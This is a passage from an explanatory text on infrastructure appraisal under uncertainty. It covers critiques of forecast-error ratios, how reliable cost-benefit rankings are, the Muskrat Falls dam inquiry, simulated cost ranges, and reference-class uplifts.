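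Flyvbjerg and Bester call such appraisals "worse than worthless" because decision makers believe they are well informed when they are not. According to an announcement from Oxford's Saïd Business School, where Flyvbjerg was a professor, investments that look profitable on paper are often unprofitable in reality. But a BCR overestimated by 50% can still be above 1 after correction.

### Välilä's reply

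The economist Timo Välilä examined whether the error ratios support conclusions about profitability. He works at the European Investment Bank but wrote in a personal capacity. His argument starts from the fact that the database counts a transport project's first-year users, not the value of its benefits. To get from users to benefits, a researcher has to assume that each user gains a fixed amount w, so that the benefits in year t are

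B_t = w × Q_t

where Q_t is the number of users. The ratio of actual to forecast benefits is then the ratio of actual to forecast users, because w cancels out. This makes the ratio easy to calculate, but it also removes the information needed for a verdict. A railway with half of its forecast passengers may be a bargain or a waste of money, depending on w.

Välilä lists seven conditions under which the error ratios would equal the error in a properly calculated BCR:

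- The project costs nothing to run and maintain.
- It has no effects outside markets, such as noise.
- Market prices reflect the true costs and benefits to society.
- All user benefits are proportional to the number of users.
- The percentage error in user benefits equals the percentage error in the number of users.
- Use stays at its first-year level throughout the project's life, or grows just fast enough to offset discounting.
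- The project brings no wider benefits to people who do not use it.

No real project meets all of these conditions, and an unmet condition can make the error larger or smaller. Running costs make it larger. Suppose the example project's yearly benefit of 10 consists of 12 in gains to users minus 2 in running costs. A 17 percent shortfall in the users' gains then reduces the net benefit by 20 percent. Demand that starts low but catches up with the forecast makes the error smaller. If the project's benefits start 17 percent below forecast and grow by 2 percent a year until they reach the forecast level, its BCR at the average cost overrun is 1.04 instead of 0.91.

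Börjesson, Jonsson and Lundberg (2014), in *An ex-post CBA for the Stockholm Metro*, estimated that wider benefits added 48 percent to the gains of the metro's users. But leaving out even large wider benefits need not distort the error ratio. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that wider benefits are roughly proportional to use. If so, by Välilä's own algebra, they have the same percentage error as the users' benefits. His list therefore shows that the ratios measure the error in a BCR imprecisely, but not that they exaggerate it.

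Välilä's stronger point concerns the level of benefits, which he assumed because the published data do not include it. In his simulations, a project's forecast benefits in the first year are worth between 10 and 50 percent of its forecast construction cost, it operates for 25 years, and the discount rate is between 4 and 10 percent. He drew 1,000 random combinations and applied the average errors of 1.43 and 0.83 to each. The NPV was negative in 12.5 percent of them. With the errors for bus rapid transit, the worst project type, it was negative in 49 percent. He concludes that projects can still benefit society even with errors this large.

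The result depends heavily on the assumed benefits. A project survives the average errors if its forecast BCR is above 1.72, so the 12.5 percent is the share of simulated projects below that level. At the middle of Välilä's range, first-year benefits are 30 percent of the construction cost, so a project would pay for itself in a little over three years and have a forecast BCR of 3.5 at a 7 percent discount rate. That is generous for a railway or a dam, and Välilä accepts that large projects with long lives may well have first-year benefits below 10 percent of cost. The example project has first-year benefits of exactly 10 percent, the bottom of his range, and would need 11 percent to survive.

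He also used the worse of the two published pairs of averages, which works against his conclusion. Repeating the calculation with the averages over projects (1.39 and 0.94) reduces the share of failures to about 7 percent.

The simulations also vary the benefits and the discount rate but give every project the same average errors, so they account for bias but not for spread or tails. A project with a forecast BCR of 3 passes easily at the average errors, but it fails about one time in nine if its benefits are 17 percent below forecast and its cost follows the illustrative lognormal distribution.

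In World Bank completion reports, three quarters of Pohl and Mihaljek's projects still met the bank's usual minimum return, which is some evidence for Välilä's view that the typical project can be worthwhile despite a badly biased appraisal. But the quarter that fell short is twice the share of failures in his simulation, and the returns in the reports were partly forecasts.

### Rankings

Ian Little and James Mirrlees, whose methods shaped project appraisal at the World Bank, argued in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (1990) that large errors can be harmless when the verdict is only pass or fail. If the bank appraises a project at a 40 percent return and it earns 20, the error makes no difference because the bank would have approved the project either way. Optimism matters mainly when it lifts a bad project over the pass mark. With a limited budget, however, the project appraised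 at 40 percent may displace one that was honestly appraised at 30.

An error common to all competing projects does little harm, since a uniform correction leaves their ranking unchanged. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that correcting different types of project by different amounts can improve the ranking. Suppose a railway has a forecast BCR of 2.0 and a road has one of 1.5. Dividing each BCR by the average error for its type gives 2.0 / 2.12 = 0.94 for the railway and 1.5 / 1.29 = 1.16 for the road. The road now ranks first, and the railway no longer passes because its BCR is below 1.

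Wider input ranges alone change the choice of projects in large investment plans less than one might expect. *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses pointless?* (Thureson and Eliasson, 2016) uses the national infrastructure plans of Sweden and Norway to simulate how uncertain inputs change which projects are chosen. Both the selection and the total benefits were "surprisingly insensitive" to uncertainty, even at high levels. Errors in construction cost and transport demand mattered most. Better forecasts would still be worth paying for, since a 10 percent reduction in general uncertainty could add nearly 100 million euros to the benefits of a national plan.

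The candidates in a national plan differ a great deal, which helps to explain this result. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that random errors distort the selection less when the best projects are much better than the rest. If two projects have forecast BCRs of 4 and 1, and their actual BCRs scatter independently around the forecasts with the σ of 0.59 used above, the project with the lower forecast turns out better only about 5 percent of the time. With forecasts of 2 and 1.56, it turns out better 38 percent of the time.

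A ranking of hundreds of varied projects can therefore be reliable as a whole while the order of any two neighbours is close to random. This matters when an appraisal compares three similar designs for one river crossing. Unlike projects in a national plan, though, such designs often share the same traffic forecast and ground conditions, so errors in those inputs partly cancel out in the comparison. The analyst should therefore concentrate on the inputs that differ between the designs.

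Börjesson, Eliasson and Lundberg (2014), in *Is CBA Ranking of Transport Investments Robust?*, studied assumptions that projects share, including future car ownership, driving costs and the relative values of different benefits. An error in one can push a whole group of projects below the pass mark. It changes their ranking only to the extent that some projects depend on the assumption more than others, as a motorway depends on car ownership more than a railway does.

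How well appraisal ranks projects also depends on the sector. Pohl and Mihaljek related the return at completion to the return at appraisal separately for each sector, allowing for factors such as inflation and commodity prices. A transport project appraised 10 percentage points above another had, on average, a return 6.7 points higher at completion. The difference was 6.1 points for energy, 2.5 for industry and 2.1 for agriculture. A gap in appraised returns is therefore a much weaker guide to which of two projects is better in agriculture than in transport.

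A sound ranking improves the choice between projects only if decision-makers follow it, but it can improve the projects on the list even when they don't. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) found that governments in both Sweden and Norway tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support, but that knowing cost efficiency would be a criterion still seemed to remove many poor projects early in planning. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) report that in Sweden a higher NPV relative to cost makes a project more likely to enter the transport agency's proposal, but is not correlated with inclusion in the final programme, which politicians decide. They also found that the requirement to appraise projects seems to make planners look for cheaper designs with nearly the same benefits.

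### What appraisal is worth when forecasts are poor

Little and Mirrlees used a small model to work out how much appraisal is worth when much uncertainty remains afterwards. A government chooses between two projects with true values x and y, where x is larger. Before appraisal it sees each value with a large random error, and appraisal removes part of that error. The value of the appraisal is

(x − y) × the reduction in the probability of choosing the wrong project

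Appraisal is worth the most when one project is moderately better. If the projects are almost equally good, a wrong choice does little harm, and if one is far better, the government would probably have chosen it anyway. The table shows the maximum value of appraisal, where σ is now the standard deviation of the error that appraisal removes and τ is the standard deviation of the error that remains.

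| σ / τ | Maximum value of appraisal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% of σ |
| 1 | 11.9% of σ |
| 1.5 | 14.9% of σ |
| 2 | 16.4% of σ |

If appraisal removes an error with a standard deviation of 50 million and leaves one of the same size, it is worth up to 6 million. If the remaining error is twice as large, appraisal is worth up to 3.5 million. The European Investment Bank's five to ten person-years of consultancy would cost 1 to 2 million at 200,000 per person-year, so appraisal can pay for itself even in the second case. Little and Mirrlees put the ratio σ / τ at about one, partly on the basis of Pohl and Mihaljek's data, and arrived at a rule of thumb that appraisal is worth about 10 percent of the standard deviation it removes.

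The model assumes that the errors average zero and are independent of each other, and the figures in the table also assume bell curves. The model therefore addresses the objection that forecasts are too uncertain to be useful, but not the objection that they are biased in favour of particular projects. Little and Mirrlees describe such a bias at the World Bank, where staff earned promotion by getting projects approved while its president, Robert McNamara, was rapidly expanding lending. The average appraised return rose from 17 percent for projects approved in 1968 to 29 percent for those approved in 1980, but the returns estimated at completion showed no similar trend. If a promoter inflates the forecasts for a favoured project, an appraisal can make the wrong choice more likely.

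### Whether wide ranges would reject everything

A common objection to wide ranges is that no project could pass a test that used them. With the illustrative lognormal, the example project's cost has a one in ten chance of exceeding 256, where its BCR is 0.61. If projects had to break even at that cost, they would need a forecast BCR of at least 2.56, even before allowing for a shortfall in benefits.

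But the objection depends on requiring projects to pass at the bad end of the range, and the range also has a good end. Under the same distribution, the project has a 38 percent chance of costing less than its forecast of 100, and a 10 percent chance of costing less than 56, the cost at which its BCR would be 2.8. Benefits can also exceed forecasts. Welde and colleagues found that the largest source of uncertainty in users' benefits was the one-off increase in traffic after a road opens, which could reduce those benefits by 20 percent or raise them by nearly 50 percent. A funder who looks only at the lower half of such a range will reject projects that are good on average.

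Still, the possible gains do not fully offset the possible losses. A project cannot cost less than nothing, so the sponsor in the example can save at most 100, but there is no such limit on overspending. The data on benefits show no gains as extreme as the cost overruns. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to a distribution's spread, is 3 for a bell curve, 6.5 for Flyvbjerg and Bester's benefit ratios and 724 for their cost ratios. A few successful start-ups can pay for many failures, but Flyvbjerg and Bester found that losses on four fifths of projects outweighed gains on the fifth whose extra benefits made up for their cost overruns.

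The no-project option has risks too, but its fixed NPV of zero makes it look safe. Suppose the example project is a flood barrier, and the yearly benefit of 10 is the average damage it prevents, based on a one in 20 chance each year of a flood costing 200. If the true chance is one in 10, the benefits double and the BCR is 3.1. If it is one in 40, the BCR is 0.78. An analyst who widens the range for the barrier's construction cost but keeps a single value for the chance of a flood has not tested the risk of not building.

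Little and Mirrlees offer a formula for how much the spread itself should count against a public project. They multiply the project's average net benefit by

1 − 2 × r × v_P × v_Y

where r is the correlation between the project's net benefit and national income, and v_P and v_Y are the standard deviations of the two, each divided by its average. The 2 is their suggested measure of how strongly society dislikes risk. If r is 0.5, v_P is 0.5 and v_Y is 0.05, the adjustment is only 2.5 percent. For a barrier that prevents the most damage in years when a flood has cut national income, r is negative and the adjustment raises the project's value.

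A wide range is seldom a reason for a government with many modest projects to reject one, if its base case is at the true average. The formula is an approximation that holds only if the project is small compared with the economy, and it leaves out the effect of a fat tail. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite the large dams of Brazil and Pakistan, and the 2004 Olympics in Greece, as investments that damaged national economies for years. When a small country or province stakes much of its public finances on one project, it has no other projects to offset a bad outcome, so the width of the range matters a great deal.

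## The Muskrat Falls dam: tests run before approval and the outcome

In December 2012, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province of about half a million people, risked much of its public finances on Muskrat Falls, a dam and 824-megawatt power plant on the Churchill River. The plant is in Labrador, the mainland part of the province, and transmission lines connect it to the island of Newfoundland, where most of the people live. Nalcor Energy, a company owned by the province, planned and built the project. In 2017, after the expected cost had risen by more than half, the government set up a public inquiry. The inquiry's report, *Muskrat Falls* (LeBlanc 2020), describes the tests and risk estimates that Nalcor made before approval, including some that it kept from the government. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

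### The two options

Nalcor compared two plans for supplying the island with electricity until 2067. In the "isolated" plan, the island would keep burning oil at its ageing Holyrood power station and later add gas turbines, some wind power and small hydro plants. In the "interconnected" plan, power from Muskrat Falls would replace Holyrood. Because the island needed electricity either way, Nalcor preferred the plan whose costs had the lower present value, using a discount rate of 8 percent in the 2010 analysis.

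In its final submission to the province's Public Utilities Board, Nalcor (2012) estimated the cost of the isolated plan at $8,810 million and the interconnected plan at $6,652 million, an advantage of $2,158 million for the dam. Fuel made up almost 70 percent of the isolated plan's cost. The consultancy Navigant had also estimated the advantage at about $2.2 billion, but CTV News reported that Navigant used Nalcor's data, so the agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts were right. At approval, Nalcor claimed an advantage of $2.4 billion, according to Uncle Gnarley (2018), a blog critical of the project.

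Nalcor had dropped a third plan at an early stage, which was to keep Holyrood running until 2041 and then buy power from Churchill Falls, a much larger plant upriver whose long-term supply contract expires that year. By Nalcor's own calculation, this would have cost $1,283 million more than building Muskrat Falls but less than the isolated plan. The dam's advantage over the next cheapest plan was therefore little more than half the published figure. LeBlanc also criticised Nalcor for discarding natural gas, more wind power and energy saving without proper study.

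### The tests

Nalcor and its reviewers ran most of their sensitivity tests on 2010 figures, including an estimated construction cost of $5 billion. Nalcor produced the results for oil prices, the loan guarantee and carbon pricing. The result for construction cost comes from a review that the Board commissioned from the consultancy Manitoba Hydro International, as reported by Bond Papers (2012), a local political blog.

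| Test | Dam's advantage, $ million |
|---|---|
| Base case (oil at $99 a barrel) | 2,158 |
| High oil price ($156) | 5,474 |
| Low oil price ($52) | 120 |
| Construction cost up 50 percent | 194 |
| Federal loan guarantee | 2,758 |
| Carbon price on fossil fuels | 2,655 |

The oil prices come from PIRA, a New York forecasting firm, and are averages for 2010 to 2017. Nalcor put the switching value for oil, the price at which the dam would lose its advantage, at 44 percent below the forecast throughout. It also ran several cases with lower electricity demand and reported that the dam remained the better option over a wide range.

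These ranges were not narrow. The tests included a 50 percent cost overrun, compared with the customary 20 percent, and an oil price almost half the forecast. The dam kept a slight advantage under the harshest test of each input, but few tests changed several inputs together. When Manitoba Hydro International did so, the advantage fell to less than $200 million, and in one case to nothing. It did not combine a 50 percent overrun with slightly cheaper oil, a scenario that Bond Papers had called likely ten months before approval.

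The published results are enough to calculate that case. A 50 percent overrun removes $1,964 million of the advantage, or about $39 million per percentage point. A 44 percent fall in the oil price removes all $2,158 million, or $49 million per point. The effects add up, because an overrun raises the cost of one plan and cheap oil mostly lowers the cost of the other. With c for the percentage overrun and d for the percentage by which oil falls short of its forecast,

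advantage = 2,158 − 39.3 × c − 49.0 × d

After a 50 percent overrun, an oil price only 4 percent below forecast eliminates the dam's remaining advantage. If the cost rises and the oil price falls by the same percentage, the two plans are equal at 24 percent. An overrun of about 33 percent is enough on its own to eliminate the dam's advantage over the plan of waiting until 2041, though it would take somewhat more if the transmission line in that plan also overran. The median overrun of past dams is also about 33 percent.

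Nalcor ran fewer tests on the updated 2012 figures, and none of them varied demand. LeBlanc found that none of Nalcor's tests in either year showed the isolated plan coming out ahead, although many plausible combinations of assumptions would have done so.

### The cost estimate and the missing reserve

The estimate at approval was $6.2 billion before financing costs. It consisted of a base estimate of $5,473 million, an allowance of $361 million for rising wages and prices, and a contingency of $368 million. The base estimate used the "most likely costs" of the planned work, which tend to be lower than average costs, as the previous section showed. Nalcor had also cut about $379 million from the figure that its engineering contractor, SNC-Lavalin, proposed.

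Nalcor set the contingency at 6.7 percent of the base estimate to reach the P50. But this P50 covered only what Nalcor called tactical risks, and left out strategic risks such as protests, a late environmental approval or a shortage of experienced dam builders. Nalcor and its risk consultant, Westney, had listed 33 strategic risks in 2010. By 2012 Nalcor had decided that 29 of them were under control or belonged with the tactical risks, and it priced only the other four.

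The project team recommended a reserve of $497 million for those four risks, which would have raised the estimate to almost $6.7 billion. Nalcor's chief executive, Edmund Martin, rejected the reserve and did not tell the government or his board about the analysis behind it. The chance of finishing within $6.2 billion was therefore well below 50%. LeBlanc concluded from Westney's advice that the firm's P75 of $7.5 billion was the best available estimate, and that Nalcor should have used it to compare the plans.

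Westney also estimated that Nalcor had a 1 percent chance of meeting its published dates, July 2017 for first power and December 2017 for full power. It put the chance of finishing within 11 months of the planned date at 25 percent, and within 21 months at 75 percent. Nalcor kept the dates and never calculated what a delay would cost, although every extra month meant buying more oil for Holyrood.

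### The outcome

The inquiry's figures for cost and schedule date from March 2020.

| Input | Forecast at approval | Range tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $6.2 billion | Up to 50% above the 2010 estimate | $10.1 billion, 63% above forecast |
| First power | July 2017 | Cost of delay not tested | Not yet reached after 32 months |
| Oil price | $99 a barrel on average for 2010–17, in the 2010 forecast | $52 to $156 | Low |
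| Electricity demand | Growth | Lower demand in 2010, no test in 2012 | Lower than at approval |

The final cost of $10.1 billion was about double the 2010 estimate of $5 billion and fell outside the tested range whichever estimate is the baseline. With financing, the total rose from $7.4 billion to $12.7 billion. The project was completed later than even Westney's P75 date. The appraisal had expected a shortage of generating capacity by 2015, but Uncle Gnarley cited a Nalcor forecast that the island's electricity demand would not return to its 2012 level until 2036.

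The oil price is harder to judge. Its tested range was wide and covered prices through 2067, so a few years of low prices do not put the outcome outside it. The oil price and demand could both recover during the decades the appraisal covers, but the construction money has already been spent.

LeBlanc describes the result as a worst case that nobody had imagined before approval, in which low fuel prices, low demand, large overruns and long delays all happened together. Some of these problems were probably linked. The Italian builder Astaldi, which had the largest contract, for the powerhouse and spillway, signed late and so began work in winter. This caused delays that raised its costs and held up other contractors. Demand may be linked to both the project's cost and the oil price. Nalcor expected growth mainly from new houses and from more homes heating with electricity. Expensive power discourages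 electric heating, and cheap oil makes oil heating more attractive while weakening the economy of a province that earns much of its income from offshore oil.

By 2016 the project needed a second federal loan guarantee, of $2.9 billion. *The Muskrat Falls Electricity Project*, a memo by the economist Feehan, judged that the guarantee had possibly saved the province from fiscal disaster, and reported fears that electricity rates would have to double.

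### Nalcor's defence

Before approval, Nalcor mainly argued that the two plans carried different kinds of risk. The isolated plan would expose households for 50 years to the world oil price, which nobody in Newfoundland could influence. Construction risk was internal and lasted about six years, and good management would reduce it. Nalcor cited Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that had judged the project better prepared than a typical megaproject. Nalcor also pointed out that the isolated plan's smaller projects could overrun too.

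Nalcor considered the high and low oil price forecasts equally likely, and the dam's average advantage across those two cases was $2,797 million, more than in the base case. Uncertainty about oil prices was therefore a reason to build the dam, which insured against high prices.

Construction risk proved harder to control than claimed. Nalcor estimated the Astaldi contract at $752 million. The two lowest of the four shortlisted bids exceeded this estimate by $400 million and the other two by $1.2 billion, and Nalcor eventually paid more than $1.9 billion. Nalcor had also told the Board that it understood site conditions along the transmission routes well, but LeBlanc found that the estimate for the line to the island relied mainly on a desk study. Many towers needed stronger foundations than planned, at up to $215,000 each instead of as little as $13,500.

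In 2013, Martin did not pass on internal forecasts that the cost had risen by $600 million to $800 million. He told the inquiry that the numbers needed further testing first. LeBlanc found this implausible, partly because Nalcor was still confirming the old estimate of $6.2 billion to the finance minister in writing.

### What a wider test would have changed

In the 2010 tests, an extra $2.5 billion of construction cost reduced the dam's advantage by $1,964 million, or 79 cents per dollar. The table applies that rate to the $2.4 billion advantage claimed in 2012 to give a rough estimate of how the ranking at approval depended on cost. The estimate ignores changes in the discount rate and the timing of spending between the two analyses.

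| Cost assumption | Construction cost, $ billion | Dam's advantage, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nalcor's estimate | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| With the strategic reserve | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Westney's P75 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Median overrun of past dams (32%) | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Break-even | 9.3 | 0 |
| Actual cost | 10.1 | −0.7 |
| Average overrun of past dams (75%) | 10.9 | −1.3 |

Neither restoring the reserve nor using the P75 alone would have changed the ranking. Even the most pessimistic cost figure from Nalcor's own consultant was $2.6 billion too low. A test based on the record of other dams would have reached the switching value. So would the median dam's overrun combined with an oil price about 17 percent below forecast, if the 2010 results for oil still held. The 75 percent overrun is the lower of the two published averages for dams, and it exceeds the actual overrun of 63 percent. Against the plan of waiting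 until 2041, the dam would probably have lost its lead under a milder test.

A wider test would therefore have changed the result, but probably not the decision in December 2012. Several warnings had already failed to stop the project. The Public Utilities Board declined to say which plan was cheaper because Nalcor's information was neither complete nor current, and ministers publicly criticised the Board. The premier, Kathy Dunderdale, turned down a broad independent review that two of her ministers supported. The government then hired Manitoba Hydro International for a second review, which left out strategic risk, and comments on the low contingency were removed from its drafts or softened. LeBlanc concluded that the government had in effect decided in advance to build, and that it wanted a route to market that avoided Québec.

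The province could still have withdrawn at tolerable cost until it completed the financing in late November 2013. By then, the bids from the contractors Nalcor went on to hire exceeded the estimate by about $600 million, or 25 percent. The inquiry's auditors found that Nalcor should have known within months of approval that its targets were almost impossible to meet, according to iNFOnews' *Muskrat Falls cost overruns obvious soon after megaproject got underway*. A published test showing the break-even cost of about $9.3 billion would have helped only if someone outside Nalcor could have compared it with the bids, which the company did not report to ministers.

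### One failed project

The inquiry took place because the project went wrong, so it cannot show how often similar projects go wrong. Suppose 100 governments approve dams after testing one input at a time, and 37 of the dams overrun by more than 50 percent, the same share as in the records of 300 dams. Investigators would find weak tests behind all 37, but they would find the same weak tests behind the other 63. They could not tell from the failures alone whether better tests would have made a difference.

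Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, though less so here, because Westney gave its 1 percent and P75 figures before anyone knew the outcome. Many large dams have overrun by more than Muskrat Falls did. The case is good evidence that a ranking can pass a 50 percent cost test and an almost equally severe oil price test, yet fail if both happen together. Measuring how often this occurs would require the pre-approval tests for dams that finished near their budgets, and governments rarely hold inquiries into those dams.

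## Estimators' ranges and ranges taken from past projects

Nalcor's P50 for Muskrat Falls depended on its own team's judgement of which risks to count. Many appraisals that use probabilities similarly get their ranges by asking the project's planners how far each cost could move. Analysts can instead take the range from the recorded errors in estimates for similar past projects, without asking what might go wrong with this one. The two ranges often differ enough to change the appraisal's conclusion.

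### Simulating the estimators' ranges

In 1970 the World Bank published two early works on appraisal under uncertainty, Reutlinger's *Techniques for project appraisal under uncertainty* and Pouliquen's *Risk Analysis in Project Appraisal*. Monte Carlo simulation spread slowly after that. Savvides's *Risk Analysis in Investment Appraisal* (1994) explains that analysts had to build a separate model for each project, often on a mainframe, until small computers became powerful enough. A World Bank transport note, *Risk & Uncertainty Analysis*, lists simulation beside sensitivity tests and switching values, and the UK government suggests simulation for costly, high-risk proposals with several very uncertain inputs.

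In Savvides's method, the analyst first builds a model that calculates the result from the inputs, then picks the few inputs that are both uncertain and important. The price of a machine may matter a great deal, but the analyst leaves it fixed if the supplier has guaranteed it. The analyst sets a lowest and a highest value for each chosen input, spreads probability between them, specifies which inputs tend to move together, and then runs the simulation. Savvides recommends a short list of inputs, because each addition makes it harder to keep the random combinations consistent. He also recommends wider limits where data are poor.

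Construction estimators apply the method to costs. *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* (Napier and Liu, 2008) describes how Australian firms do this. Engineers, managers and the client meet in a workshop and agree on a best, a most likely and a worst cost for each item in the estimate. They separately list events that may never happen. If an event has a 50 percent chance and would cost up to A$200,000, the computer first randomly determines whether it happens in each run and then, if it does, how much it costs. After about 5,000 runs, the estimators sort the totals and read off percentiles such as the P50 and P90.

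Contractors often turn the three numbers into a triangular distribution. The probability rises in a straight line from the best value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to zero at the worst. Suppose the example project's estimators put its cost at 90 at best (a), 100 most likely (m) and 130 at worst (b). Then

average = (a + m + b) / 3 = 106.7

P90 = b − √(0.1 × (b − a) × (b − m)) = 119

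In this model a cost of 131 is impossible, however many simulations are run. But few workshop participants have seen the worst that can happen, so some consultants treat the lowest and highest estimates as the P10 and P90 instead of the end points. Doing this in the example, while keeping the triangular shape, moves the end points out to 77 and 149 and raises the standard deviation from 8.5 to 14.9. Napier and Liu's interviewees did not think that the choice of distribution noticeably affected the results, but in this example the results clearly depend on what the estimators mean by "worst".

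### Correlation between cost items

A larger problem arises when the computer adds up the items. Suppose estimators divide the example project's cost of 100 into 25 equal items, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent. If the computer draws the items independently, expensive foundations in one run often come with a cheap roof, and the errors largely cancel. For n equal items, each with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the total is

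s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between any two items. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The total has a standard deviation of 4 percent if the items are independent and 11.5 percent if their correlation is 0.3.

| Number of equal items | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 11.5% |
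| 100 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 6.4% | 11.0% |

If the items are treated as independent, an estimator can make the total look more certain by dividing it into more items, without learning anything new about the project. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation never drops below 11 percent, however many items there are. Correlation has a much larger effect on the chance of extreme costs. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance that the project costs more than 120 is about one in 25 with a correlation of 0.3 and one in 3.5 million with independent items.

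Cost items usually move together, because a shortage of contractors or a late permit raises the cost of many of them at once. *A Method for Treating Dependencies Between Variables* (Sim, 2005) describes a gap between acknowledging that correlation matters and including it in a model. Modelling it is hard partly because 25 items form 300 pairs, and nobody has data on most of them. It is simpler to draw a value for the shared cause, such as the wage level, once in each run and apply it to every item it affects.

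Correlation cannot make up for item ranges that are too narrow. Even if all 25 items always moved together, the total's standard deviation would be only 20 percent, while Flyvbjerg found 30 percent for road costs and 38 percent for rail. To match those figures, the estimators would have to widen the item ranges or add events they had left out.

### Simulated percentiles and final costs

Napier and Liu found little published evidence on how accurate simulated percentiles are, so they compared the simulations for 11 water projects around Sydney with the final costs. Ten of the projects have published P10 and P90 values. Nine of the ten final costs fell between these values, when about eight would be expected to if the ranges were accurate, and the other fell below its P10.

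Most of the projects also finished under budget or only slightly over. In six projects, the client and the builders shared the risks and usually set their target at the P50. Two of these finished below the target and four above it, three of them by less than 1 percent. In the other five, the client usually set the budget at the P80 or P90, and all five finished under it.

However, the researchers left out projects with many large scope changes. They also subtracted from the final costs any increases caused by risks missing from the simulation, most of which they considered unforeseeable. Their results therefore show that the workshops estimated known risks well, but a sponsor also has to pay for unknown ones. The ranges were also very narrow, with a gap between the P10 and the P90 of only 2 to 8 percent of the target cost in the projects with shared risks.

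British railway data are consistent with this. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) revisited their earlier study of rail improvement projects. At three later planning stages, the median final cost was within 1 percent of the simulated average. At the two earliest stages, where the comparison was with a plain estimate instead of a simulation, the median overruns were 40 and 60 percent. The later simulations therefore forecast the typical project's cost well, but the medians can't show whether a P80 or P90 was accurate.

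The consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020) argues in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* that conventional methods, including simulation, estimate the typical project accurately but leave some projects with large overruns. Muskrat Falls, which cost a third more than the P75 estimated by Nalcor's own consultant, fits this description, but it is only one case.

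### Reading an uplift from past projects

Reference class forecasting ignores most of the project's details. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out the steps for the British Department for Transport. The analyst picks a group of completed projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, normally with at least ten members. The analyst calculates each project's percentage cost overrun and sorts the overruns from lowest to highest. Unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, the analyst treats the new project as an ordinary member of the group, finds the overrun that a chosen share of the group stayed within, and adds that percentage, called the uplift, to the cost estimate.

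The distinction comes from Kahneman's work on the planning fallacy. He calls a forecast built up from the project's own plan the "inside view" and one based on similar projects the "outside view". The British transport guidance *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires the outside view for optimism adjustments.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 uplifts for roads are 15 percent at the P50, 32 percent at the P80 and 45 percent at the P90. Planners of a £100 million motorway who accept a one in five chance of an overrun would use the P80 uplift and budget £132 million. The table applies his uplifts to the example project and compares the results with the two simulations of 25 cost items.

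| Source of the range | P50 cost | P80 cost | P90 cost | BCR at the P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, independent items | 100 | 103 | 105 | 1.49 |
| Simulation, correlation 0.3 | 100 | 110 | 115 | 1.36 |
| Past roads | 115 | 132 | 145 | 1.08 |
| Past railways | 140 | 157 | 168 | 0.93 |
| Past bridges and tunnels | 123 | 155 | 183 | 0.85 |

The customary 20 percent cost test exceeds the P90 of both simulations, so it looks severe to anyone who trusts them. In the reference classes, a 20 percent overrun is only slightly larger than the median for roads and smaller than the median for the other two project types. If the example project is a railway, its reference-class P80 cost is just above its switching value of 156.

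Flyvbjerg's classes contained 172 roads, 46 railways and 34 bridges and tunnels. Only three of the railways and four of the bridges and tunnels were British. Flyvbjerg thought that missing data on bad projects probably made these uplifts too low.

Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts in 2020 with many more projects. The table shows them in percent for new projects at the decision to build. The last column gives the P80 at the earliest approval stage, when sponsors have only an outline.

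| Type | Projects (British) | Average | P50 | P80 | P80 at the outline stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 (18) | 30 | 19 | 60 | 121 |
| Roads | 977 (202) | 22 | 16 | 47 | 108 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 (6) | 28 | 20 | 62 | 123 |
| Buildings | 149 (25) | 44 | 13 | 84 | 145 |
| IT | 5,303 (171) | 42 | 0 | 50 | 111 |

The P50 uplift for rail fell from 40 to 19 percent, which raises the example project's BCR at that percentile from 1.12 to 1.31. The P80 uplift for roads rose from 32 to 47 percent, partly because the 2004 uplifts apply to a budget that includes standard contingencies, while the 2020 uplifts apply to a bare estimate. If the old road budgets included a 10 percent contingency, as British highway budgets once did, a 47 percent uplift on the bare estimate equals 34 percent on the budget (1.47 / 1.10 = 1.34). The same correction makes the fall for rail even larger, so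 the larger sample must explain most of that fall.

The P50 does not change between the outline stage and the decision to build. Oxford Global Projects suggests that sponsors become attached to early estimates, and that only the minority of projects with major changes of scope become much more expensive during planning. This matches the Swedish records, in which a few extreme cases caused most of the increase. But for all five types, the P80 is exactly 61 points higher at the outline stage than at the decision to build, which suggests that the consultants added one common adjustment for the planning stage instead of measuring it for each type. De Reyck and colleagues also doubted the figures, because their own railway data had led them to expect a higher P50 at the earliest stage.

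### The average, the median and the P80

Flyvbjerg recommended the P50 for funders with many projects, who can use savings on one to cover overruns on another, and the P80 or P90 for a sponsor who has no other money. De Reyck and colleagues object that a funder with many projects needs the average, which is higher than the median when a few projects overrun badly. By the 2020 figures, a programme of many railways that budgets each one at its P50 would spend about 9 percent more than its budget (1.30 / 1.19 = 1.09), while one that budgets each at its P80 would set aside 23 percent more than it expects to spend.

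Even the published averages are too low for this purpose, because Oxford Global Projects dropped the lowest and highest 5 percent of projects before calculating them. It did so to keep extreme cases from producing very large uplifts. De Reyck and colleagues argue that extreme cases are an important part of the risk, and suggest removing only those that look like data errors.

Trimming can reverse the result of an appraisal. If the example project's cost follows the lognormal distribution with an average of 143, trimming lowers the average to 134. With the power-law tail, trimming lowers it from 166 to 138, which turns an average loss of 9 into an average gain of almost 19. Trimming may also have lowered the IT uplift. The trimmed average is 42 percent, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues later reported 73 percent for 5,360 IT projects, probably mostly the same ones.

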